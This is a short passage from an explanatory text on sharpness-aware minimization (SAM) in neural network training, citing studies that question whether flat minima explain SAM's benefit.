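The size of the batch used to compute δ* also matters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in 2022 that SAM helps when it computes a separate perturbation for each small group of examples, but hardly at all when it computes one perturbation for the whole training set. The second version is closer to the formula above, so the formula can't fully explain the benefit. Baek and colleagues reported in 2024 that, when some training labels are wrong, SAM's advantage peaks early in training. At that point the weights are still far from any minimum, so the flatness of the final minimum can't be the cause.
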